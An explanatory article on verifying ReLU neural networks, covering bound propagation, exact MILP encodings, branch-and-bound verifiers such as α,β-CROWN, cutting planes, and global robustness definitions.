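# Partial MILP for verifying neural networks: choosing which ReLUs to encode exactly when branch-and-bound stalls

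## How bounds, relaxations and exact encodings describe a ReLU network

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Interest grew after researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies even though they differ very slightly, often imperceptibly, from ordinary ones. An attack can find such inputs, but a failed attack does not prove that none exist. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) describes several defences that looked successful when published but later failed against a new kind of attack.

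Partial mixed-integer linear programming (partial MILP) is a verification method that encodes a few of a network's non-linear units exactly and approximates the others. It combines two older ways of writing a network as linear constraints, one exact and one approximate.

### The network and the property to prove

A feed-forward network passes an input vector through a sequence of layers. In the notation of Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, a recent study of partial MILP, layer i has a weight matrix Wⁱ and a bias vector bⁱ and computes

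zⁱ = Wⁱ ẑⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ, then ẑⁱ = ReLU(zⁱ),

where ẑ⁰ is the input. The last layer has no ReLU, and its z is the output. Each entry of z is the value of one neuron before its activation function, and the same entry of ẑ is the value after it. For a single neuron the letters x and x̂ will do. The activation function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) has two linear modes: inactive, with output 0, and active, with output x.

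A ReLU network is linear apart from its ReLUs. If each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a single linear function, which is easy to analyse. Verification is hard because k unfixed ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ such functions.

A verification question consists of a network, a bounded set of inputs and a property of the output. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2020) reduce every such question to a minimization problem. They add layers to the network so that it has a single output that is positive exactly when the property holds, then minimize that output over the input set. A positive minimum proves the property. If the minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

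Most studies test local robustness, which requires a network that assigns an input v to class c to assign every input within a distance ε of v to c as well. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), so the permitted inputs form a small box around v. For each other class t, a verifier can minimise the score of c minus the score of t over this box. The network is robust at v if every minimum is positive. Global robustness, which compares any two nearby inputs in the whole domain, is a separate property and is harder to prove.

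*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definitions, in which a proof method is sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Approximate verifiers stay sound by computing a set that contains every value the network can produce. If the whole set satisfies the property, so does the network. If part of the set violates it, the violation may be real or an artefact of the approximation, so the instance remains undecided. A complete verifier settles every instance given enough time, but under a time limit it too leaves some undecided.

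A verifier's theoretical soundness assumes exact arithmetic. Zombori and colleagues and, separately, Jia and Rinard found that floating-point rounding makes some complete verifiers unsound, according to *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020).

Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-complete, a result the same survey attributes to earlier work that includes Katz and colleagues' *Reluplex* (2017), an early complete verifier. No algorithm is therefore expected to be fast on every instance. Approximation is also hard, since unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust distance.

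### Stable ReLUs and interval bounds

Many ReLUs behave linearly on a small input set. Suppose a verifier has computed a lower bound LB and an upper bound UB on a neuron's value x, valid for every permitted input. If UB ≤ 0, the ReLU is always inactive and its output x̂ is 0. If LB ≥ 0, it is always active and x̂ = x. In both cases the ReLU is stable, and one linear equation describes it exactly. It is unstable only when LB < 0 < UB.

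The number of unstable ReLUs predicts how long exact verification takes much better than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two classifiers of handwritten digits that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained by different methods. The first had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the second had 546 and took 136 seconds. Part of that difference arose because the bounds also immediately ruled out more of the competing classes in the first network (6.6 on average, against 3.1 in the second).

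The simplest way to get LB and UB is interval propagation. Split the weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. The bounds on the next layer before its ReLUs are then

new LB = W⁺·LB + W⁻·UB + b, new UB = W⁺·UB + W⁻·LB + b,

and the ReLU replaces any negative bound by 0. This costs four matrix-vector products per layer, about as much as running the network.

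The drawback is that a neuron's interval doesn't record how its value depends on the inputs. Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs v₁ and v₂, each between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons p = v₁ + v₂ and q = −v₁ − v₂, and the output y = −p̂ − q̂. The property to prove is y > −5. Interval propagation puts both p and q in [−4, 4], so p̂ and q̂ lie in [0, 4] and y in [−8, 0], and the proof fails. No input can produce y = −8, because that requires p̂ and q̂ to both be 4, and since q = −p, one of them is always 0. Their sum is |v₁ + v₂|, which never exceeds 4, so the true minimum of y is −4 and the property holds.

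### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps some of this dependence. CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), and DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), do this in much the same way. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores the two numbers LB and UB, and two linear expressions in earlier neurons that bound its value from below and above (*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, 2025).

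For an unstable ReLU, the upper expression is the line through the ends of its graph at LB and UB, UB(x − LB)/(UB − LB). The lower expression is a line αx with α between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set α = 1 when UB ≥ |LB| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always made the lower line parallel to the upper one. On the larger ReLU networks in their main comparison, the adaptive choice certified distances 19 to 26% greater than Fast-Lin did and took about 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

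To bound a neuron from below, the verifier starts from the neuron's weighted sum and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU output with a positive weight by its lower line and each one with a negative weight by its upper line. Then it substitutes the weighted sums of the layer before, collects terms, and repeats until only the network's inputs are left. The result is a single linear expression w·v′ + d in the input v′. Its minimum over the box of radius ε around v is w·v + d − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which can be computed without a solver. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³, and Zhang and colleagues report about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

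On the toy network the method succeeds. Both ReLUs have LB = −4 and UB = 4, so their upper lines are (p + 4)/2 and (q + 4)/2. Both outputs enter y with weight −1, which calls for the upper lines:

y ≥ −(p + 4)/2 − (q + 4)/2 = −(p + q)/2 − 4 = −4,

because p + q = 0. The cancellation that interval propagation could not see happens by itself once the bounds are expressions in the inputs.

The bound is exact only because the true minimum happens to lie at the ends of the range, where the two upper lines touch the ReLU. At v₁ + v₂ = 0, the real network gives p̂ = q̂ = 0, but the upper lines allow p̂ = q̂ = 2. In a deeper network, later neurons combine such values with others, and errors of this kind reach the result.

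### The exact encoding of one unstable ReLU

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has linear constraints and a linear objective, and some of its variables may take only whole-number values. One variable a, restricted to 0 or 1, is enough to describe an unstable ReLU without error. Tjeng and colleagues use four constraints:

- x̂ ≥ x
- x̂ ≥ 0
- x̂ ≤ UB·a
- x̂ ≤ x − LB(1 − a)

When a = 0, the ReLU is inactive. The third constraint becomes x̂ ≤ 0, which together with the second forces x̂ = 0. The first then requires x ≤ 0, and the fourth, x̂ ≤ x − LB, already holds because x is never below LB. When a = 1, the ReLU is active. The fourth constraint becomes x̂ ≤ x, which together with the first forces x̂ = x. The second then requires x ≥ 0, and the third, x̂ ≤ UB, already holds. At x = 0, either value of a is allowed and gives x̂ = 0.

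Encoding a whole network this way takes one equation for each weighted sum, one for each stable ReLU, these four constraints for each unstable ReLU, and a pair of inequalities for each input. The objective is to minimise the margin. This full MILP has the same minimum as the network, so a solver that runs to the end gives a complete answer. Lomuscio and Maganti had already verified networks with a MILP solver in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017). Tjeng and colleagues' tool, MIPVerify, made the approach practical for much larger networks, mainly by using tighter bounds LB and UB.

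### The triangle relaxation and its gap

Dropping the whole-number restriction turns the MILP into a linear program (LP), which is solvable in polynomial time. The variable a can then take any value from 0 to 1, which allows additional pairs (x, x̂).

The two lower constraints do not involve a, so they are unchanged. From above, x̂ can be as large as the smaller of UB·a and x − LB(1 − a), for whichever a makes that smaller value greatest. The first expression rises as a grows. The second falls, because LB is negative. The best a is therefore where they meet:

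UB·a = x − LB(1 − a), which gives a = (x − LB)/(UB − LB).

This always lies between 0 and 1, and putting it back gives

x̂ ≤ UB(x − LB)/(UB − LB).

Together with x̂ ≥ 0 and x̂ ≥ x, this upper line, which DeepPoly and CROWN also use, encloses a triangle with corners (LB, 0), (0, 0) and (UB, UB). The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU over this range. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this relaxation to Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). They add that the triangle is the best convex description only if nothing is known about x beyond its bounds. In a network, x is a weighted sum of earlier neurons, and constraints that use this can shrink the region further.

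An LP keeps both lower sides of the triangle for every neuron, whereas DeepPoly and CROWN use only one lower line per neuron. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Salman and colleagues that methods propagating linear inequalities this way can never be tighter than the LP.

The error of the relaxation is easy to compute. The vertical distance between the upper line and the ReLU grows as x goes from LB to 0, since the line climbs while the ReLU stays flat, and shrinks from 0 to UB, since the ReLU climbs faster than the line. It is largest at x = 0, where it equals

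−UB·LB/(UB − LB).

The largest gap is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 0.75 for [−1, 3]. It is always less than the smaller of UB and |LB|, and it shrinks to 0 as either bound approaches 0, where the ReLU becomes stable.

### Why early bounds matter most

LB and UB are constants in the encoding, so they have to be computed before the constraints are written, and looser bounds make larger triangles. Errors in early layers also affect later ones. If x̂ can be too large by 0.5, a neuron in the next layer that receives it with weight 2 can have an upper bound that is too large by 1, and errors from other neurons add to that. The wider range then makes that neuron's triangle larger. For example, a neuron whose true range is [−0.1, 1] has a largest gap of about 0.09. If loose bounds in earlier layers widen the computed range by 0.9 at each end, to [−1, 1.9], the gap grows to about 0.66, and the next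 layer receives this larger error. If the true range were [0.1, 1], the ReLU would be stable with exact bounds, but loose bounds could make it appear unstable and introduce an error. Tightening the bounds on an early neuron shrinks its triangle, which narrows the ranges of the neurons it feeds and shrinks their triangles too, and some later ReLUs turn out to be stable.

Liao and colleagues computed bounds for the third layer of a small digit classifier twice, once after bounding the second layer with LPs and once after bounding it with a more exact method. The third-layer ranges were much narrower in the second case.

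Tjeng and colleagues removed their improvements from MIPVerify one at a time. In one test they replaced LB and UB in the ReLU constraints with −M and M, where M is the larger of |LB| and UB, as several earlier MILP verifiers had done. This encodes a neuron with range [−0.1, 3] as if its range were [−3, 3], which raises the largest gap in its relaxation from about 0.1 to 1.5. The mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds.

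Computing good bounds also takes time, so MIPVerify tries interval propagation first and solves an LP for a neuron only if the intervals do not determine its sign. It stops once a ReLU is provably stable, because a tighter bound would not improve its encoding. Using LPs from the start roughly doubled the time spent on bounds.

### Linear program or full MILP

The time needed to solve an LP over triangles grows polynomially with the size of the network, but the method can still be slow in practice. The tightest version solves LPs for every neuron, layer by layer, to obtain LB and UB. Li and colleagues put this at several hours to several days for one instance on a typical classifier of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The result is also loose, since the distance it certifies is usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the one a complete verifier finds.

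A full MILP has no such looseness, but in the worst case the solver must check every combination of modes, and each additional unstable ReLU doubles the number of combinations. How often it finishes in time depends on the network. MIPVerify handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs and ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test images. That network had been trained to be easy to verify, which left it misclassifying 73% of unaltered test images. Liao and colleagues ran a full MILP on a digit classifier that had only 500 ReLUs and 99% accuracy but had not been trained for easy verification. The solver averaged 6,100 seconds per image, with a limit of 10,000, and proved local robustness for 40% of the images. After attacks, as many as 90% could still have been robust, so half of all the images remained undecided.

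## Why branch-and-bound stalls on hard instances

Branch-and-bound (BaB) lies between the LP, which is often too loose, and the full MILP, which is often too slow. It starts from a relaxation that is quick to compute and makes ReLUs exact one at a time, only where the relaxation fails. Many of the strongest verifiers work this way.

### Splitting one ReLU at a time

As before, the network has a single output y, and the property holds if y is positive on the whole input set. BaB then takes these steps:

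1. Compute a lower bound on y with a relaxation. If the bound is positive, the property holds and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one in which its input x is at least 0 and one in which x is negative. In each case that ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation.
3. Bound y in both cases, and discard any case whose bound is positive.
4. Split the remaining cases again, on other ReLUs, until none remain.

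Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU in a case, the network is linear there, so a negative minimum gives a real counterexample. BaB is therefore complete given enough time.

A single split can be enough to verify a small network. Suppose a network has one input v between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons p = v and q = v − 1, and the output y = 2.5 − 2p̂ + 3q̂. The true minimum of y is 0.5, at v = 1, so the property y > 0 holds. The triangle relaxation allows p̂ = 1.5 at that input, where the real value is 1, and this lowers the bound to −0.5. Splitting on p gives two cases. If p is inactive, p̂ = 0 and y is at least 2.5. If p is active, p̂ = v exactly, and the relaxed minimum is 0.5. Both bounds are positive, which proves the property.

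Which ReLU the verifier splits affects how many more splits it needs. Verifiers usually rank the candidates by a quick estimate of how much each split would raise the bound. BaBSR and FSB are two common scores for this.

### How α,β-CROWN bounds many cases at once

Earlier BaB verifiers solved an LP for every case. A split is easy to add to an LP, since x ≥ 0 is just one more linear constraint, but LP solvers are slow and hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). CROWN-style bound propagation consists mostly of matrix products, which run well on a GPU. The verifier α,β-CROWN takes a batch of open cases, splits each one, bounds all the new cases together and keeps those that remain undecided. In the experiments below, a batch held 512 or 1,024 cases.

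Plain CROWN cannot make full use of a split. It can replace the two lines around a split ReLU with the exact mode, but its last step minimises a linear expression over the whole input box, including inputs that violate the split. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solved this with Lagrange multipliers, adjustable weights that move a constraint into the objective.

Suppose propagation gives y ≥ 2v₁ + v₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a split requires v₁ + v₂ ≥ 0. The minimum over the box is −3, at v₁ = v₂ = −1, but that point violates the split. Subtracting β(v₁ + v₂) from the expression, with β ≥ 0, still gives a valid lower bound wherever the split holds, because the subtracted amount is never negative there. For β = 1, the expression becomes v₁, whose minimum over the box is −1. This is also the true minimum of 2v₁ + v₂ among inputs that satisfy the split.

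Each split ReLU gets its own β. Any non-negative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps of gradient ascent without finding the best value. The same steps adjust α, the slope of each unstable ReLU's lower line. In the small network above, CROWN's fixed rule would give q's lower line a slope of 0, and the bound for the active case would be −1.5. A slope of 2/3 raises the bound to 0.5, the same as the LP's.

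With the best α and β, this bound matches that of an LP with the same split constraints and the same LB and UB for each neuron. It can be tighter, because the verifier can also adjust those neuron bounds, which a typical LP verifier keeps fixed. Wang and colleagues report that BaB with these bounds ran up to 1,000 times faster than BaB with LPs.

α,β-CROWN, the tool built on this work, won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Liao and colleagues. The organisers run every entry on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest among 8 teams on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports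 that α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools in 2026, ahead of Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

Those rankings mostly measure what a verifier can decide within minutes. The 2026 rules cap the total of all time limits in a benchmark at six hours, which is an average of about 3.6 minutes per instance for 100 instances. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an undecided instance scores 0. Liao and colleagues consider the recent benchmarks rather easy, with most instances solvable in tens of seconds. A tool can therefore win the competition and still stall on instances that need far longer.

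### What more time can buy

If every path through the search needs k splits before its bound becomes positive, the search ends with 2ᵏ cases. The number of cases a verifier can bound grows only in proportion to its running time, so doubling the time allows one more level of splits. Raising the limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds, a factor of 200, adds log₂(200), or about 7.6, levels. A thousandfold speed-up from faster hardware or faster bound computation would likewise add only about 10 levels.

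Doubling is the worst case, and real searches often do better because many cases close early. Suppose each split of an open case leaves, on average, m open cases, where m is at most 2. After k levels there are about mᵏ open cases. If m = 2, a 200-fold increase in time allows the 7.6 extra levels just calculated. If m = 1.2, it allows about 29. If m is 1 or less, the number of open cases does not grow, and the search may end quickly even on a network with many ReLUs. We cannot tell from the doubling argument alone how large m is for a given instance.

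### The time-limit experiment

Liao and colleagues measured the effect of time by running α,β-CROWN with three time limits on the first 100 test images for each of seven networks. The first five networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, and their names give the number of layers and of ReLUs per layer. The other two classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The "possibly robust" column excludes images that the network misclassifies or for which an attack found a counterexample, so it is an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

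| Network | ReLUs | Possibly robust | Proved, 10 s | Proved, 30 s | Proved, 2,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 500 | 90% | 33% | 35% | 40% |
| 5×200 | 1,000 | 96% | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| 8×100 | 800 | 86% | 23% | 28% | 28% |
| 8×200 | 1,600 | 91% | 35% | 36% | 37% |
| 6×500 | 3,000 | 94% | 41% | 43% | 44% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

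On 5×100, a time limit 200 times as long raised the share of proved images from 33% to 40% and the average time per image from 6.9 to 1,026 seconds. Half of all the images were still undecided. On CNN-B-Adv, the longer limit raised the share of proved images from 34% to 42%, and at most 62% could be proved.

Over the six networks with undecided images, raising the time limit from 10 to 30 seconds added 19 proofs, and raising it from 30 to 2,000 seconds added only 10. By the doubling argument, the first increase allows fewer than two more levels of splits and the second about six. If the unproved images had been spread evenly over the levels, the second increase should have settled almost four times as many as the first. Some of the first 19 proofs may be due to the fixed setup time of each run, which takes up a larger share of a 10-second limit. Even so, most of the images left after 30 seconds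 were probably many levels away from a proof.

For one digit image and the 6×500 network, counterexamples appear at a distance ε of about 0.11, but α,β-CROWN could prove robustness only up to 0.0467 in 10,000 seconds.

MN-BaB, another BaB verifier, also stalls. On 5×100, it left 60% of the images undecided after 30 seconds and 50% after 2,000 seconds. On 6×500, the same increase in time reduced the undecided share only from 58% to 55%. The share fell more on CNN-B-Adv, from 43% to 24%, which Liao and colleagues think is because 30 seconds was too short for MN-BaB on a network of that size.

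### Size and training

The ResNet in the last row has 215 times as many ReLUs as the 5×100 network, yet α,β-CROWN settled every image, taking 2 seconds on average. As in Tjeng and colleagues' tests, a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify, and how it was trained matters more.

The ResNet's developers trained it to be easy to verify, which greatly reduced its accuracy. The other six networks are "verification-agnostic", meaning that nobody trained them specifically to be easy to verify. Liao and colleagues take the term from Dathathri and colleagues. Five of the six classify at least 97% of the unaltered images correctly, and the sixth, CNN-B-Adv, classifies 78%.

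Liao and colleagues argue that developers cannot always avoid the stall by training networks for verification from the start. For instance, the people who verify a network may have no access to its training data, or the training workflow may already be fixed. They need a verifier that also works on networks that were not specially trained.

Liao and colleagues chose networks that were mostly hard to verify, because existing tools already handle easy ones well. Results on these six networks therefore show that branch-and-bound can stall, even with only 500 ReLUs, but not how often it does. Liao and colleagues were also comparing α,β-CROWN with a rival method of their own. They reused α,β-CROWN's published settings for these networks and changed only the time limit, so other settings might have done better.

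### Other exact methods on the smallest network

Liao and colleagues also tried Marabou, nnenum and the full MILP on 5×100, each with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. Marabou, a descendant of Reluplex, treats the mode of each ReLU as a logical variable and learns from contradictions it finds during the search. The verifier nnenum computes a geometric set that contains all possible outputs and refines the set where it is too large.

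| Method on 5×100 | Time limit | Proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,000 s | 40% | 1,026 s |
| Marabou 2.0 | 10,000 s | 28% | 6,200 s |
| nnenum | 10,000 s | 49% | 4,995 s |
| Full MILP | 10,000 s | 40% | 6,100 s |

Only nnenum proved more images than α,β-CROWN, and it too gained little from extra time. It proved 46% of the images with a limit of 2,000 seconds, and raising the limit to 10,000 seconds added three images. On CNN-B-Adv, with the 2,000-second limit, nnenum left 40% of the images undecided, twice as many as α,β-CROWN did.

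Liao and colleagues' label for these methods, "non-BaB", is a little misleading. Gurobi, which solves the full MILP, uses branch-and-bound internally, and Marabou also searches through ReLU modes. All of them face the same doubling, so it isn't surprising that they stall on the same network.

### Tighter bounds mean fewer branches

BaB researchers have a good answer to the doubling argument. They tighten the bounds to shorten the search instead of running it longer. A case closes as soon as its lower bound is positive, so if a tighter bound closes a case k levels earlier, the verifier avoids up to 2ᵏ cases below it. Better bounds therefore reduce the exponent, while more time or hardware only multiplies the number of cases the verifier can handle.

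The clearest evidence comes from refined β-CROWN, a variant that uses a full MILP to compute very accurate bounds for neurons in the early layers before it starts BaB. On 5×100, it left 13% of the images undecided, taking 92 seconds on average, while α,β-CROWN left 50% undecided with the 2,000-second limit. On 5×200, it left 9% undecided, compared with 46% for α,β-CROWN. Most of the images that α,β-CROWN left undecided were therefore robust, and a better attack could not have decided them because they have no counterexamples.

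The weakness of this variant is that the full MILPs take a lot of computation. On the eight-layer networks, refined β-CROWN could solve them for only some of the neurons, and it left 21% and 16% of the images undecided. It could not run on 6×500 or CNN-B-Adv.

#### Cutting planes

Adding constraints can also tighten a bound. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every whole-number solution of a MILP satisfies but some solutions of its LP relaxation do not. Adding a cut removes part of the relaxation error and leaves the exact problem unchanged. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the first bound-propagation method that can use arbitrary cuts. GCP-CROWN gives each cut a multiplier, much like the β of a split, and the bound stays sound for any valid cut.

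GCP-CROWN runs a MILP solver only to generate cuts. This works well on small networks, but on large ones the solver may not find any cuts before time runs out. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, which avoids the solver by deriving cuts from subproblems that BaB has already closed.

Suppose BaB has proved the property in the case where ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active. With the binary variables of the exact encoding, which are 0 for inactive and 1 for active, this becomes

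a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1.

In the relaxation, where each variable can take any value from 0 to 1, the cut rules out combinations such as a₁ = a₃ = 0.3. More generally, a closed case with a set A of active splits and a set I of inactive ones gives the cut

(sum of a over A) − (sum of a over I) ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of ReLUs in A. Such a cut removes only inputs for which the property is already proved, so it cannot hide a counterexample.

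By itself, the cut does little in the search that produced it. If BaB first split on ReLU 1, every case on the other side of that split has a₁ = 1, so the inequality already holds there. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut by dropping the splits that seem to have contributed least to the bound and checking whether the rest still give a proof. If "ReLU 3 is inactive" is enough without ReLU 1, the cut becomes a₃ ≥ 1, and the verifier can treat ReLU 3 as active everywhere else.

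BICCOS also builds several shallow search trees before the main search, each with different splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others. The main search explores the cases with the fewest splits first, because short paths give cuts that apply more widely. If BICCOS finds no useful cuts, it behaves much like ordinary BaB.

On CNN-B-Adv, with a time limit of 200 seconds, β-CROWN proved 47.5% of the images robust, GCP-CROWN 49.0% and BICCOS 54.5%. At most 65% could have been robust, so β-CROWN left 17.5% undecided and BICCOS left 10.5%. This seven-point gain is larger than the two points that Liao and colleagues gained by raising the time limit for α,β-CROWN from 30 to 2,000 seconds, though they used a different set of images, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

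The gains were smaller on larger networks. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark from VNN-COMP 2024, BICCOS proved 125 out of at most 168 instances, while β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN each proved 119. Zhou and colleagues' comparison on adversarially trained networks left out the five digit classifiers from the time-limit experiment, so it does not show how much inferred cuts would help on the networks where BaB stalled most.

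Liao and colleagues did not run GCP-CROWN, because it needs a commercial solver they did not have, and they do not mention BICCOS. Their time-limit experiment therefore tests BaB with one set of bounds, and later versions with cuts may stall less.

#### Constraints on a few neurons together

The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately, which limits how tight it can be. Constraints that involve several ReLUs can be tighter, but generating them for the whole network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose the neurons using a score adapted from one that branch-and-bound verifiers use to pick the next split.

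For d chosen neurons, the method considers 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations of their values, which is 4 for two neurons and 20 for three. For each combination, it computes a bound in each mode of the chosen ReLUs and keeps the weakest, so that the constraint holds in every mode. It then uses LPs to tighten the bounds on neurons throughout the network. It can repeat this process up to ten times, but only before the search begins. During the search, Marabou uses its usual bounds, which take less computation.

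Shmuel and Katz tested this on 344 local robustness queries about digit classifiers, with a time limit of 14,100 seconds. With the new constraints, generated for a few carefully chosen neurons, Marabou solved 301 queries, 49% more than the 202 it solved without them. The average time for a solved query fell from 751 to 619 seconds. A version that generated such constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94 queries, because it spent too long generating them.

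The gain varied between networks. On one network with eight layers, the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100, while on another, both versions solved 18 out of 36. Many easy queries, which did not need the extra constraints, became slower. None of the tested networks used ReLUs alone. Most used LeakyReLU, a variant with a small slope in place of the flat part, and the others mixed several activation functions. The results support treating a few neurons more exactly, but they are not a direct test on ReLU networks like those in the time-limit experiment.

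#### Bounds from above

All of these methods raise the lower bound on y. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) also looks for a better upper bound. The value of y at any permitted input is an upper bound on the minimum of y, and if that value is negative, the input is a counterexample. Verifiers usually look for counterexamples with an attack called PGD, which follows the gradient of the output and often ends at a point far from the true minimum.

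E-Globe instead encodes each unstable ReLU exactly, without a binary variable. It introduces two non-negative variables r and s, sets x = r − s and x̂ = r, and requires r·s = 0. At least one of r and s must then be 0, so r equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A nonlinear solver can search this formulation quickly, but it may stop at a local minimum. E-Globe also uses the ReLU modes at the point where the solver stops to help choose the next split. β-CROWN supplies the lower bounds.

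On 100 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.03, E-Globe's upper bounds were on average 0.003 above the true minimum, while PGD's were 0.204 above it. Li, Kazi and colleagues also report that E-Globe found an upper bound for every image and that PGD found one for only 42%. That comparison is unfair to PGD because they count it as giving no bound whenever it finds no counterexample, even though any permitted input gives a valid upper bound.

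On problems with more than about 120 binary variables, the upper-bound solver was typically about 100 times faster than a MILP solver. However, the MILP solver can prove that a property holds, while an upper bound can only refute it or show how much further the lower bound could rise. To prove a property, E-Globe still needs BaB to raise the lower bound above 0. Li, Kazi and colleagues illustrate the full search on only one difficult instance, where their way of choosing splits raised the lower bound faster than FSB did, most clearly after about 200 rounds of splitting.

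E-Globe stops when the upper and lower bounds are within a chosen tolerance ε of each other. If the lower bound is then negative and the upper bound positive, the instance remains undecided, and Li, Kazi and colleagues class their method as formally incomplete. They call the result "ε-global" because it is within ε of the global minimum of y. This describes the accuracy of the optimisation and does not imply global robustness, since the properties they test are local, each concerning the inputs near one given image.

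## Global robustness and other non-local properties

Every result so far concerns local robustness. Global robustness covers a whole domain, such as all possible images of a given size. Katz and colleagues introduced it with *Reluplex* and could prove it only for small networks. Liao and colleagues give it as an example of a problem with too many branches for BaB, but they do not test it in their experiments.

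### Two free inputs

Let f be one output of a network and D a set of inputs, usually a box. In the version used by Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, f is (δ, ε)-globally robust on D if

for all v and v′ in D, ‖v − v′‖ ≤ δ implies |f(v) − f(v′)| ≤ ε.

The distance between two inputs is again the largest change in any single coordinate. Here δ limits this distance, as ε did in the local definition, and ε now limits the change in the output. Some papers swap the two letters.

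Local robustness fixes v and lets only v′ vary, within a small box around v. Global robustness also lets v vary anywhere in D. A verifier can find the smallest valid ε for a given δ by writing the network's constraints twice, once for v and once for v′. It then constrains each coordinate of v′ to lie within δ of the same coordinate of v, and maximises f(v′) − f(v). One maximisation is enough because swapping v and v′ reverses the sign of the difference.

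The second copy of the network is needed because both inputs vary, not because the definition compares scores instead of classes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2017) also define a hybrid that fixes v and limits how much each class's score can change within δ of it. The scores at v are then constants, so one copy is enough. They recommended the hybrid for the time being because the verifiers of 2017 could not handle the global definition on networks of useful size.

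### Why local proofs are not enough

A network can be locally robust at a thousand test images and fail at the next one. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, argue that adding more local proofs does not solve this, because a finite set of small neighbourhoods cannot practically cover such a high-dimensional space. Covering the domain of 28×28 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 would take 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes of width 0.1.

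Suppose a car's control system uses a network to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead from a camera image, then sets the car's acceleration from that estimate. To show that the car will not crash in the next three seconds, engineers need to bound the network's error on images the camera has not taken yet. A local proof cannot provide this bound because it needs a specific image to start from. Proving robustness for each image as it arrives would take too long in most practical systems, according to Wang, Huang and Zhu. Global robustness guarantees in advance that disturbances changing each pixel by at most δ add at most ε to the network's ordinary error. Wang, Huang and Zhu apply this guarantee to a simulated cruise-control system.

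The global definition also covers many inputs that don't matter, since almost every point in the space of images is meaningless noise. Two noise images can violate the property even if the network behaves well on every image it will ever receive. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen accept this because limiting D to meaningful images would require a formal description of them, which generally does not exist. A proof of global robustness covers all meaningful inputs, but a counterexample may have no practical importance.

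### Why a classifier cannot always keep its class

No useful classifier on a box satisfies the most obvious global version of local robustness, which requires any two inputs within δ of each other to have the same class. Suppose the network assigns v to class A and v′ to class B. The straight line from v to v′ stays inside the box, and we can place points along it so that consecutive points are at most δ apart. If each point had the same class as the next, v′ would be in class A too, so two consecutive points must have different classes, however small δ is. The same reasoning applies to any connected domain, so the property holds there only if the classifier assigns every input the same class. If the domain consists of separate pieces more than δ apart, the class can change from one piece to another.

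The (δ, ε) definition avoids this problem by comparing scores. When applied to every class score, it allows the class to change as long as no score changes by more than ε. The class still can't change if the top score leads every other score by more than 2ε, because the top score can fall by at most ε and the others can rise by at most ε.

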